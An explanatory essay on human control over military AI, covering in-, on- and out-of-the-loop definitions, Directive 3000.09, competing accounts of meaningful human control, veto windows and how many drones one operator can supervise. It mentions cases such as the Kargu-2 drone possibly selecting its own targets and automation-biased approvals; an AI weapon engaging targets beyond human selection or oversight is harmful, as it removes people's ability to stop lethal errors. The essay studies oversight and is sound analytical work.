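# Human control over AI in military teams: how much authority to delegate, and how to keep oversight when AI is built into the soldier

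## What do in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop mean?

The question of human control over military AI is which parts of finding, choosing and striking targets armed forces should hand to machines. Machines have done some of this work for decades, but they can now do far more. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) counts autonomous drones and ground robots among the important features of the war in Ukraine, and cites reports that the US air strikes on Iran in 2026 relied on AI-enabled target selection. Armies are also putting AI into soldiers' sights and displays, and researchers are trying to connect it to the nervous system.

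Most of the debate is framed in terms of whether a person is in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. The loop is the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that leads to a strike. People use these phrases loosely. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warned that different groups use competing definitions, some describing what a weapon can technically do and others what an army permits it to do.

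### From detection to damage assessment

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy enemy tanks behind a ridge. Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps this takes, and a person can be involved in every step or hardly any.

Targeting begins with detection. An analyst can watch a drone's footage, or software can scan it and flag only the frames that seem to show a vehicle, in which case the analyst never sees the rest. The next step is to identify whether the vehicle is a tank and whose it is. A person can compare its shape with known types and ask neighbouring units where their own vehicles are. Alternatively, a classifier, a program trained to sort images into categories, can assign a label and a confidence score. A person or software then has to track the tanks and rank them against other possible targets.

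The next step is choosing what to strike. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls this step target selection and defines it as picking out an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A person can choose from the raw images, approve a target the machine proposes, or watch the machine choose and stop it if necessary. The machine can also choose with no person involved.

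In the next step, engagement, a gunner can steer a missile all the way to the tank or leave the last seconds to its seeker, the sensor in the nose. On some weapons, the operator can still call off the attack while the missile is in flight. In the last step, damage assessment, an analyst or a program compares pictures from before and after the strike. The result determines whether the brigade fires again, so a mistake affects the next cycle.

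A person can also exercise control before the chain starts, when a commander decides which weapon to send, where, when and against what kind of enemy. US policy gives that decision great weight. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, explains that the "human judgment" the Pentagon requires means broad involvement in how, when, where and why forces use a weapon. Once a person has assessed the surroundings and decided to deploy the weapon, it can operate autonomously.

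### What the law asks of the attacker

Three rules of the law of war bear on these steps, and all three address the people who plan and carry out attacks.

Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. If attackers are still unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.

Proportionality forbids an attack if its planners should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule compares expected harm with expected advantage, so the number of civilians a strike actually kills does not determine whether it was lawful.

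The principle of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The duty to cancel an attack is hard to apply to some weapons. If nobody can recall a weapon after launch, the commander has to take all precautions beforehand, by limiting where it flies, how long it flies and what it can attack.

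A weapons review comes even earlier. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the U.S. Department of Defense requires its own legal review whenever it acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. These reviews cover the weapon and its intended use, so the attacker must still judge at the time whether a particular strike is lawful.

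### Three positions and three classes

A person is in the loop when the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected or approved. A person is on the loop when the weapon can select and engage targets by itself while the person supervises and can stop it in time. A person is out of the loop when the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets and no one can intervene.

The U.S. Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." It must do both. A missile that flies itself to a tank the gunner picked engages the target without help but does not select it, so the missile is semi-autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator." The department also defines operator-supervised autonomous weapon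 systems, which are autonomous weapons designed to let the operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur."

The two vocabularies match fairly well. "In the loop" corresponds to "semi-autonomous", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) treats the two as synonyms. "On the loop" corresponds to "operator-supervised". "Out of the loop" covers autonomous weapons that are not operator-supervised.

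Under the Pentagon's directive, a supervised weapon is still an autonomous weapon. An official who calls a ship's defensive gun "not autonomous" because a sailor watches over it is using the word differently from the Pentagon. People also often misread the Pentagon's demand for human judgment as a demand for a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service expressly denies that the two are the same. The "select and engage" test has spread beyond the Pentagon. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, copies it almost word for word, adding only that the operator is human.

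A "semi-autonomous" weapon can also do more on its own than the term suggests. The U.S. Department of Defense allows such a weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise the ones the operator selects, time the shot and guide itself to the target. These functions make up most of the kill chain, and the operator has to keep control only of the decision about which targets to engage.

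The public also seems to care about this distinction. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they were lethal and how automated they were. Support fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, including China and the United States.

### How specific is a specific target group?

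Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on how broad a selection the operator makes. The U.S. Department of Defense requires a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a type, such as one model of tank. A weapon sent after "the tanks behind that ridge" is therefore semi-autonomous, but one sent to look for "any tank of this model" is not, because the weapon itself selects which tanks to attack.

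From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters. Its operators chose a type of target and an area, and the drone found the individual radar. Just Security therefore considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

"Fire and forget" missiles are closer to the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Some lock on only after launch, when the seeker switches on and homes in on whatever is in its field of view, so strictly speaking the seeker picks the object it hits. The department still counts these missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the only targets in view at that moment are the ones the operator selected. The operator makes that selection by carefully aiming and timing the launch, with some chance of error.

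The definition of a specific target group also sets no time limit on a selection. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to take cover, and the definition doesn't settle whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one. Another paragraph of the directive helps a little by requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to break off or ask the operator. But the swarm may still find a tank within those limits that never belonged to the formation. Nobody selected that tank, and it is hard to see how the swarm would distinguish it from the others.

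### A setting as well as a property

Whether a human is in, on or out of the loop is often the user's choice rather than a fixed feature of the weapon.

The American company Anduril makes two drones, the Altius 600 and 700, which can recognise and track targets by themselves and hunt in coordinated groups. According to Just Security, the company has advertised the Altius with an "operator on the loop", meaning that a person supervises while the drone flies the whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that once the Altius has identified a potential target, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort, which puts the operator in the loop. The hardware is the same in both descriptions, but the software configuration and standing procedure differ.

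AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Here too, operators of earlier versions used less autonomy than the drone offered. It could pursue a selected target even after losing the data link, but they flew it by hand until the final dive.

The Pentagon's definitions are ambiguous for weapons that have both modes. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if it "is intended to" engage only targets that an operator has selected. An Altius that can select its own targets but is configured to engage only those an operator has selected seems to fit both definitions. Just Security resolves the conflict by reading the test for autonomy as "able and authorized", which is sensible, though the directive's definition doesn't mention authorisation. The Pentagon deals with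 part of the problem elsewhere in the directive. It groups weapons that have both modes with autonomous ones for senior approval, and it forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon outside its approved category without new permission.

It is also hard for outsiders to check which setting a weapon was used in. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council said Libyan government forces had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. Because there was no data connection between operator and drone, some analysts concluded that it had chosen its own targets. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator performs the strike missions. Wreckage would not settle the matter, because a drone directed by a person can be physically identical to one that found its own target.

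An operator's position can change during a flight. Somebody who supervises a drone by radio is on the loop only while the radio works. If the enemy jams it, the drone has to turn back, wait, or carry on alone. Whoever programmed that response decided in advance whether the operator would drop out of the loop.

### Rating automation level by level and step by step

Engineers who study how people work with machines have long used finer measures than three positions. The best known comes from underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms under the sea, and they ranked the ways of dividing a task between person and computer on a scale of ten levels. In the simplified form that later writers use, it runs as follows:

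1. The person does everything and the computer gives no help.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
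9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

"In the loop" covers a wide range of the scale, from level 1 to level 5. Level 6 is the clearest case of a person on the loop. From level 7 upward, the person learns of an action only after it has happened, if at all. Whether that still counts as supervision depends on whether there is anything left to stop.

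The differences among the lower levels can affect how accurately people decide. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and choose a friendly unit to fight it. Some saw a plain list of possible pairings with distances and similar facts. Others saw a ranked list, the software's top three pairings, or its single best choice. Every participant was in the loop, but when the software was wrong, accuracy dropped sharply among those given any of the three kinds of recommendation and not among those given the plain list.

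A weakness of a single scale is that it gives one number to a job with several parts. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. In the kill chain, acquiring information means detection, and analysing it includes identification and tracking. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a profile of four ratings.

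Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo apply the model to THAAD, a US Army system for shooting down ballistic missiles. Its automation is relatively high for acquiring information, analysing it and selecting a decision, but low for the action itself, which a person controls. By the usual label, THAAD has a human in the loop. But the system has detected the incoming missile, identified it and selected a response before the person does anything. The person then approves or rejects that response, relying on information the system has gathered and analysed.

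Operators of the Switchblade 600 watched the video, recognised the target and chose it, and the machine took over for the final dive. Automation was low for the decision and high at the end of the action, nearly the reverse of THAAD. The term "in the loop" covers the operators of both systems, even though the Switchblade operator makes nearly all the judgments and the THAAD operator makes one.

Parasuraman and his co-authors conclude from this that designers can automate the gathering and analysis of information to a very high degree, but where lives are at stake they should automate decisions only moderately and leave the final one to a person. One of their reasons is that information tools, unlike recommendations, leave the raw data in view. That was true of the list in the experiment, but it is less true of software that searches more video than any staff could watch and shows the analyst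 a handful of frames, because the operator cannot choose to select or spare a target that the software leaves out.

Another reason the loop label misses this kind of automation is that it describes weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems from Directive 3000.09, so a program that only proposes targets to a headquarters falls outside the three classes, however heavily the staff relies on it. Just Security observes that in the war in Iran AI was already automating or advising on parts of the kill chain that come before anyone aims a weapon. This is why there is interest in a more demanding standard, meaningful human control, which concerns what the person can actually understand and affect. Jungherr and colleagues write that it is "not enough that a human is formally 'in the loop.'"

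### The augmented soldier

Human augmentation makes it harder to tell where the machine ends and the person begins, a distinction that everything above relies on. The most prominent official treatment is *Human Augmentation* (2021), which the UK Ministry of Defence's in-house think-tank produced with the German armed forces' planning office. It offers a conceptual model and treats augmentation as converging with other fields, including sensors and artificial intelligence. The campaign group Drone Wars UK, in *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation to fully exploit drones* (2021), called the study disturbing and summarised its argument as being that people are the "weakest link" in modern warfare, so armed forces need to use science to improve them.

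The Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* recounts how fighters have long taken opioids and amphetamines to gain an edge in battle. Such drugs are augmentation in the broad sense, but here "augmented soldier" means only a soldier with worn or implanted technology that extends their perception, thinking or movement.

The technology falls into three groups, based on how closely it is tied to the soldier's body. Worn displays, such as headsets and smart rifle sights, change what the soldier sees by laying symbols over the scene, such as a red box around a figure in a doorway. The soldier can take them off. Devices that act on the body are more closely tied to it. An exoskeleton adds force to the limbs, and electrical stimulation can make a muscle contract. Brain-computer interfaces are the closest. They decode brain signals into commands, and some designs also stimulate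 the brain.

Of the four functions, the display takes over part of acquiring and analysing information, and the body-worn device takes over part of the action. The brain interface affects the decision itself, because a computer has to judge from a noisy signal whether the soldier has given a command.

On paper, all three leave the soldier in the loop. Directive 3000.09 defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", and a weapon is semi-autonomous if such a person selected the target. The definition was written for somebody at a console. It does not cover what drew the operator's attention to the target, or whether the operator meant to send the signal that the computer interpreted as a command to fire.

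## What makes human control meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the weapons debate in April 2013, when the British campaign group Article 36 criticised its government's policy on drones. The group's paper, *Killer Robots* (2013), contrasted two official statements. A minister had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 doctrine note from the UK Ministry of Defence described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human approval. According to the note, this would be legal if the software properly assessed the law's requirements.

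Both statements can be true if "human control" is defined loosely enough. The group pointed out that somebody always sets some of the mission's parameters, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of human control alone rules out almost nothing. It added the word "meaningful" and listed minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, why the system proposed a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must also be accountable for the outcome.

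The group wanted this control over individual attacks, each of which can include several objects. It thought control stops being meaningful when an autonomous weapon carries out several attacks that each need a new assessment of the target, the surroundings and the likely effects.

### From a campaign paper to the UN talks

The phrase spread quickly. Later in 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. In November Article 36 put the idea to delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Meaningful human control was a major theme when those states held their first talks on autonomous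 weapons in May 2014.

*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, observed that people were dropping the last three words of "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The shortened phrase could refer to control over a weapon system, over its critical functions, or over each attack. The difference matters for a ship's anti-missile gun, because its crew controls the system by switching it on and off, but nobody controls each shot. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and the Harvard law clinic IHRC, applied the phrase to the functions of selecting and engaging targets.

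In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed the principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the international consensus goes no further than this principle.

### Why pressing a button is not enough

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that this is not meaningful control. The person is in the loop, because nothing fires without them, but they exercise no judgement, since they know nothing that could make them hold back. If an engineer replaced them with a wire from the light to the trigger, the weapon would strike the same targets.

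Too little time has the same effect as too little information. If operators have to approve an attack before they can watch the camera footage, even excellent footage can't change their answer. In its 2014 standards, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars, therefore called for operators to have enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target, the need for the attack and the harm it might do by accident. It also called for them to have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly.

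A person can rely on a machine for information and still exercise meaningful control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range sees only what sensors and processors supply. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, count that pilot as being in control because the pilot combines this information with other knowledge about the weapon, the possible targets and the overall situation, and then judges whether the shot is lawful.

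### Four accounts of control

Horowitz and Scharre worked backwards from practice. They examined how forces use weapons on the ground, in the air and at sea, looked for what the cases had in common, and arrived at three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
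3. Design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon.

They consider ICRAC's standards unrealistic. Commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and even a thrown rock cannot be recalled. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles or rockets without a person approving each shot, and these systems have caused little controversy. They argue that a definition that ruled out such weapons would miss what is new about autonomy.

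The weakness of this method is that it fits the definition to accepted weapons, so current practice is almost guaranteed to meet it. If an accepted weapon already gives its operator too little control, the definition won't reveal that. CNAS (2015), the think tank where both men worked, told the UN meeting that the components help explain how people control existing weapons, but left open whether states should adopt the concept at all.

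*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on the philosophy of free will, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons. The paper extends this idea to a decision process that includes operators, software and weapons, and sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

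The tracking condition is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The test is counterfactual, and they take it from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system that checks for children near a target meets it if both of these hold:

- If children were present, the system would indicate that they were.
- If children were not present, the system would not indicate that they were.

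A system's good record is not enough to make human control over it meaningful. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies unfailingly, but it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A program that identifies tanks could have the same flaw and still pick out real tanks for weeks, then fail when the scenery changed.

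The tracing condition concerns people's understanding. Among those who design or use the system there must be at least one person who:

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracing requires one person to have both the necessary knowledge of the machine and a sense of responsibility for its use. In one example, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. Tracing fails because nobody in either group meets both requirements.

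On this account, the reasons that the system tracks can be those of a designer, a commander or a legislator rather than the operator's. A weapon could therefore be under meaningful human control even if nobody approves each attack, though the two philosophers doubt that current systems could achieve this on an unstructured battlefield. An attack can also be under meaningful human control and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions for control and is therefore culpable.

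Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn tracking and tracing into something engineers could build. Their examples were automated cars and hiring software, but the four properties they propose apply to weapons too:

1. People explicitly define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate, and the machine stays within those limits.
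2. The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities.
3. The people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect the machine's actions to decisions by people who knew they were responsible.

The third property is that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability, which includes having the time and tools to act. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but merely signs off on the software's recommendations. The manager has authority but, without engaging in the assessment, has little ability to use it, and so should not carry the whole responsibility. The fourth property is that people must know they are responsible when they decide, and an investigator must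 later be able to trace a harmful outcome back to their decisions.

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, surveyed what states, campaigners, international organisations and scholars had said about the concept between 2013 and 2021, and sorted their demands into five elements: awareness of the weapon and its environment, choice of weapon ("weaponeering"), control of the context, prediction, and accountability. Control of the context includes limits on where and for how long the weapon operates.

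Most earlier proposals listed separate criteria, whereas Kwik's elements depend on one another. A commander who understands the weapon and the surroundings can choose a suitable weapon and set sensible limits on its use. Awareness and limits together let the commander predict what the weapon will do. Prediction supports accountability, because it is hard to convict someone of a violation that they neither intended nor could foresee. Poor awareness therefore weakens all the other elements. The survey gave every statement equal weight, whoever made it, so it is good evidence of what people have asked for, but it can't show that meeting those demands would be enough for meaningful control.

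### Human judgment, human control, or both

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control." Its directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Pentagon's 2023 revision deleted several references to "control." According to Human Rights Watch, an official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The group prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act that stops a weapon from doing harm. It also objects that the directive does not say what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN said in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate because the right level changes with the environment.

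The expert group negotiating under the conventional weapons treaty has since moved to a third wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe this change in *Meaningful Human Command*, though they prefer the term "command" to "control".

Suppose a drone with no radio link spends six hours searching a stretch of sea and attacks any warship of a certain type. The American wording permits this if the commander judged the situation properly before launch, because it doesn't require judgment after that. Article 36's wording requires control over individual attacks, so it forbids this if the drone makes several attacks that call for separate consideration.

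The expert group's wording seems to fall between these. It requires control as well as judgement, so a government would have to point to something that constrains the drone, such as a boundary or a time limit. Unlike Article 36's wording, "context-appropriate" allows looser limits on the open ocean than near a busy port. As written, the expert group's wording is at least as strict as the American one, but the difference in practice is smaller than the words suggest because the Pentagon directive separately limits time and area.

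"Meaningful human control" can also be the most permissive of the three. Without the reference to individual attacks, and in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, it could cover a weapon that soldiers use by rote, within limits that designers and legislators worked out for them. The American wording, by contrast, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise judgment.

### Twenty targets in ten minutes

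Suppose software at a headquarters nominates twenty targets and shows an operator an image, a label and a confidence score for each. The operator is formally in the loop, but approves all twenty after an average of thirty seconds on each.

The operator is clearly not in control by ICRAC's standards. Nobody can gain full awareness of twenty places in ten minutes, and half a minute is very little time to weigh the need for an attack against the accidental harm it may do.

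Article 36's answer depends on how many attacks there are. Twenty tanks in one column may count as a single attack, and ten minutes could be enough to approve it. Twenty buildings in a city would be twenty attacks, each with different neighbours and effects. The group also requires that the operator have information about why the software picked a building, which a label and a score don't provide. Article 36 has since described meaningful control as legal decision-making and "deliberative moral reasoning" for each attack, which seems hard to fit into thirty seconds for each building.

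Horowitz and Scharre set no minimum time for a decision. They accept that soldiers entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. They also let people rely on one another's work, as a pilot does when bombing a target that lawyers and staff chose beforehand. If analysts had vetted the twenty targets, the operator would be in much the same position as the pilot and would meet Horowitz and Scharre's standard. If no one had vetted them, the operator would be relying on software, which cannot be held responsible for its part in the decision as the pilot's colleagues can for theirs. The operator would then need enough information on the screen to judge, without help, whether each strike is lawful.

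For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, pace alone does not determine whether control is meaningful. Their tracking condition depends on whether anything would have stopped the strike if the fourteenth target had been a school. An army could test this by planting a school in the list during an exercise. A commander who understood the software's limits and accepted responsibility for the strikes could satisfy the tracing condition, even if the operator understood very little. This system could therefore meet both conditions even though Article 36 would judge that it lacks meaningful control, while a slower system could still fall short if the software hid facts that a careful operator needed.

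Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would probably disagree about the same operator, even with that commander in charge. The operator has the authority to reject a target but, at this pace, little ability to tell which ones to reject. Blaming the operator for a wrong approval would therefore mean blaming them for a mistake they had little ability to catch, however expert the commander is. The army would have to slow the list down or hold whoever set the pace responsible.

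The ten minutes come late in Kwik's chain. The staff would exercise most of their control earlier, by learning how the software performs in this terrain, choosing weapons that suit the targets, and confining the list to an area where they knew civilians were absent. If they did all that, a quick approval might be well founded; otherwise, another ten minutes at the same screen would add little.

Kwik also names three ways awareness fails: the operator does not understand the system, does not know the situation on the ground, or suffers from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Either automation bias or a good list would produce twenty approvals out of twenty, so an investigator cannot tell from the approvals alone which it was.

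### Is the phrase too vague to apply?

Critics have said almost from the beginning that "meaningful human control" is too vague. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition it might be "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". The International Committee of the Red Cross's blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018) complained that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the operational context. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the concept still has no universally accepted definition and is not part of existing humanitarian law.

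This objection is serious because, as the twenty targets show, the accounts give different verdicts on the same facts, so a government could adopt whichever one justifies what it already does. Inspectors would struggle to detect this. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute contrasts meaningful control with banned chemicals, which an inspector can detect in a weapon. Control is a relation between people, technology and context, so taking the weapon apart will not reveal it.

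Article 36 deliberately left the phrase "meaningful human control" open. Richard Moyes, its managing partner, called it "a space for discussion and negotiation" (quoted in Kwik). That made sense as a way to start talks, but more than a decade later it is a weak defence for leaving the phrase undefined.

People can test the elements of meaningful human control one by one even if they never agree on the whole definition. An examiner can time how long operators spend on each target, ask them why the software nominated it, and plant false targets in an exercise to see how many mistakes they catch. Records would show whether anyone measured the software's error rate in the conditions where the army uses it, who set the limits on area and time, and whose decision led to each strike. Commanders who dislike the term would still want most of this information.

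These tests are better at showing that control is missing than that it is sufficient. The person with the fire button fails nearly all of them, but no account includes a threshold for how many planted schools an operator must catch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that somebody has to set a reasonable threshold for reliability, and that people may disagree about which moral reasons are relevant.

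Like meaningful human control, the proportionality rule in the law of war is imprecise. As Article 36 observes, no one can say exactly where civilian harm becomes excessive, but commanders have to apply the rule anyway. The comparison helps less with designing a weapon than with judging a strike, because a commander can weigh harm against advantage case by case, but the engineer who builds the approval screen has to decide in advance how many seconds the operator will get.

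## When is there too little time for a person to intervene?

A supervisor can stop a weapon only during the veto window, which opens when the supervisor can first learn what the weapon is about to do and closes when an order to stop would no longer work. If the supervisor needs longer than that to notice the problem, understand it and decide, they are nominally on the loop but cannot intervene in time.

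### Calculating the veto window

For a weapon that shoots down incoming missiles or drones, the calculation starts with the time to impact, which is the distance at detection divided by the speed. The sensors use up part of that time working out what is approaching and where it is heading. The weapon uses up another part aiming, firing and reaching the target. The rest is available to a person:

veto window = time to impact − sensing time − time the weapon needs to act

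The two cases below are illustrations. The times for the sensors and the weapon are assumptions, not measurements of a real system.

| | Missile | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at detection | 20 km | 300 m |
| Speed | 680 m/s | 42 m/s |
| Time to impact | 29 s | 7 s |
| Sensing time (assumed) | 5 s | 2 s |
| Time the weapon needs (assumed) | 12 s | 2 s |
| Veto window | 12 s | 3 s |

Suppose an operator needs two seconds to notice an alarm, five to understand what the system is about to shoot at, and three to decide. Those ten seconds just fit into the window for the missile, but they are more than three times as long as the window for the drone. Both windows are upper limits, because the crew has less time if the weapon fires as soon as it is ready instead of waiting until the last useful moment.

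The drone is much slower than the missile but leaves less time because the sensors pick it up so late. Detecting it at 600 metres instead of 300 would add seven seconds to the time to impact. The sensors and the weapon would take no longer than before, so the veto window would grow from three seconds to ten. Ships have a similar problem with missiles that skim the waves, because the curve of the Earth hides the missiles from radar until they are a few tens of kilometres away.

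Designers can also reduce the time a person needs to intervene. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared ways of alerting people who supervised autonomous ground and air vehicles. Touch cues, alone or combined with visual ones, made supervisors more aware of hazards than visual cues alone, without adding to their workload. Some researchers hope to save more time with brain interfaces that detect an operator's reaction before the operator can press a button.

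If the operator runs out of time, what happens depends on whether the weapon needs approval to fire or fires unless vetoed, not on the length of the window. A weapon that needs approval doesn't fire, so the missile may hit the ship. If the operator only has a veto, the weapon fires, and people on board die if the approaching object was an airliner.

### How defensive weapons came to have automatic modes

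In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with anti-ship missiles, and navies began to look for defences that could react within seconds. In 1980 the US Navy brought Phalanx into service, a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles in the last few kilometres of their approach. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires by itself. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot, a land-based air defence system, also have modes in which the computer can fire without a person approving each shot.

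In a foreword to *Human, Machine, War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025), the historian Lawrence Freedman points out that only a machine can calculate quickly enough a missile's path, what it might hit and which interceptors are available. He adds that the task also suits a machine because it is relatively narrow and comes with plenty of information, whereas many other military problems are complex and depend on unreliable networks.

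Attackers can also fire several missiles at once. An operator who needs ten seconds per decision and has a twelve-second window can judge only one of three missiles that arrive together. The crew can still exercise control beforehand by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode and which directions it covers, but this depends on anticipating what might fly into the area. Short windows contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of friendly jets in 2003 and to the cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

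### How many machines can one person supervise?

Engineers estimate this with a measure called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up to that level. The formula is:

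fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

One operator can handle seven machines if each can run alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 10 seconds of attention (its interaction time). After attending to the first machine, the operator spends a minute on the other six, and by then the first needs attention again. A machine that needs constant steering has a neglect time of almost zero, so its operator can handle only one.

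The formula assumes that only one machine needs help at a time. In practice, two may need help at once, and one has to wait. A machine may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time. If waiting takes another ten seconds in the example above, fan-out drops from seven to four.

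In one experiment, 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each person had one of four levels of computer help. At the highest level, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones one person could handle by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of help.

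Most of the waiting, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, came from problems operators had not noticed, such as a drone flying into a danger zone. The version with the veto did best, but its predicted capacity still fell by 36%. The operators who struggled most had software that warned them of busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The percentages are rough, because there were only three people at each level and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. The order of causes is more informative, because it suggests that a longer veto window won't help an operator who is looking elsewhere.

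Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found another source of error in the formula. Neglect time mixes how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. Their experiment showed that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots a person can handle, and that this error grows as the operator's estimate of how long a robot can manage alone becomes less accurate.

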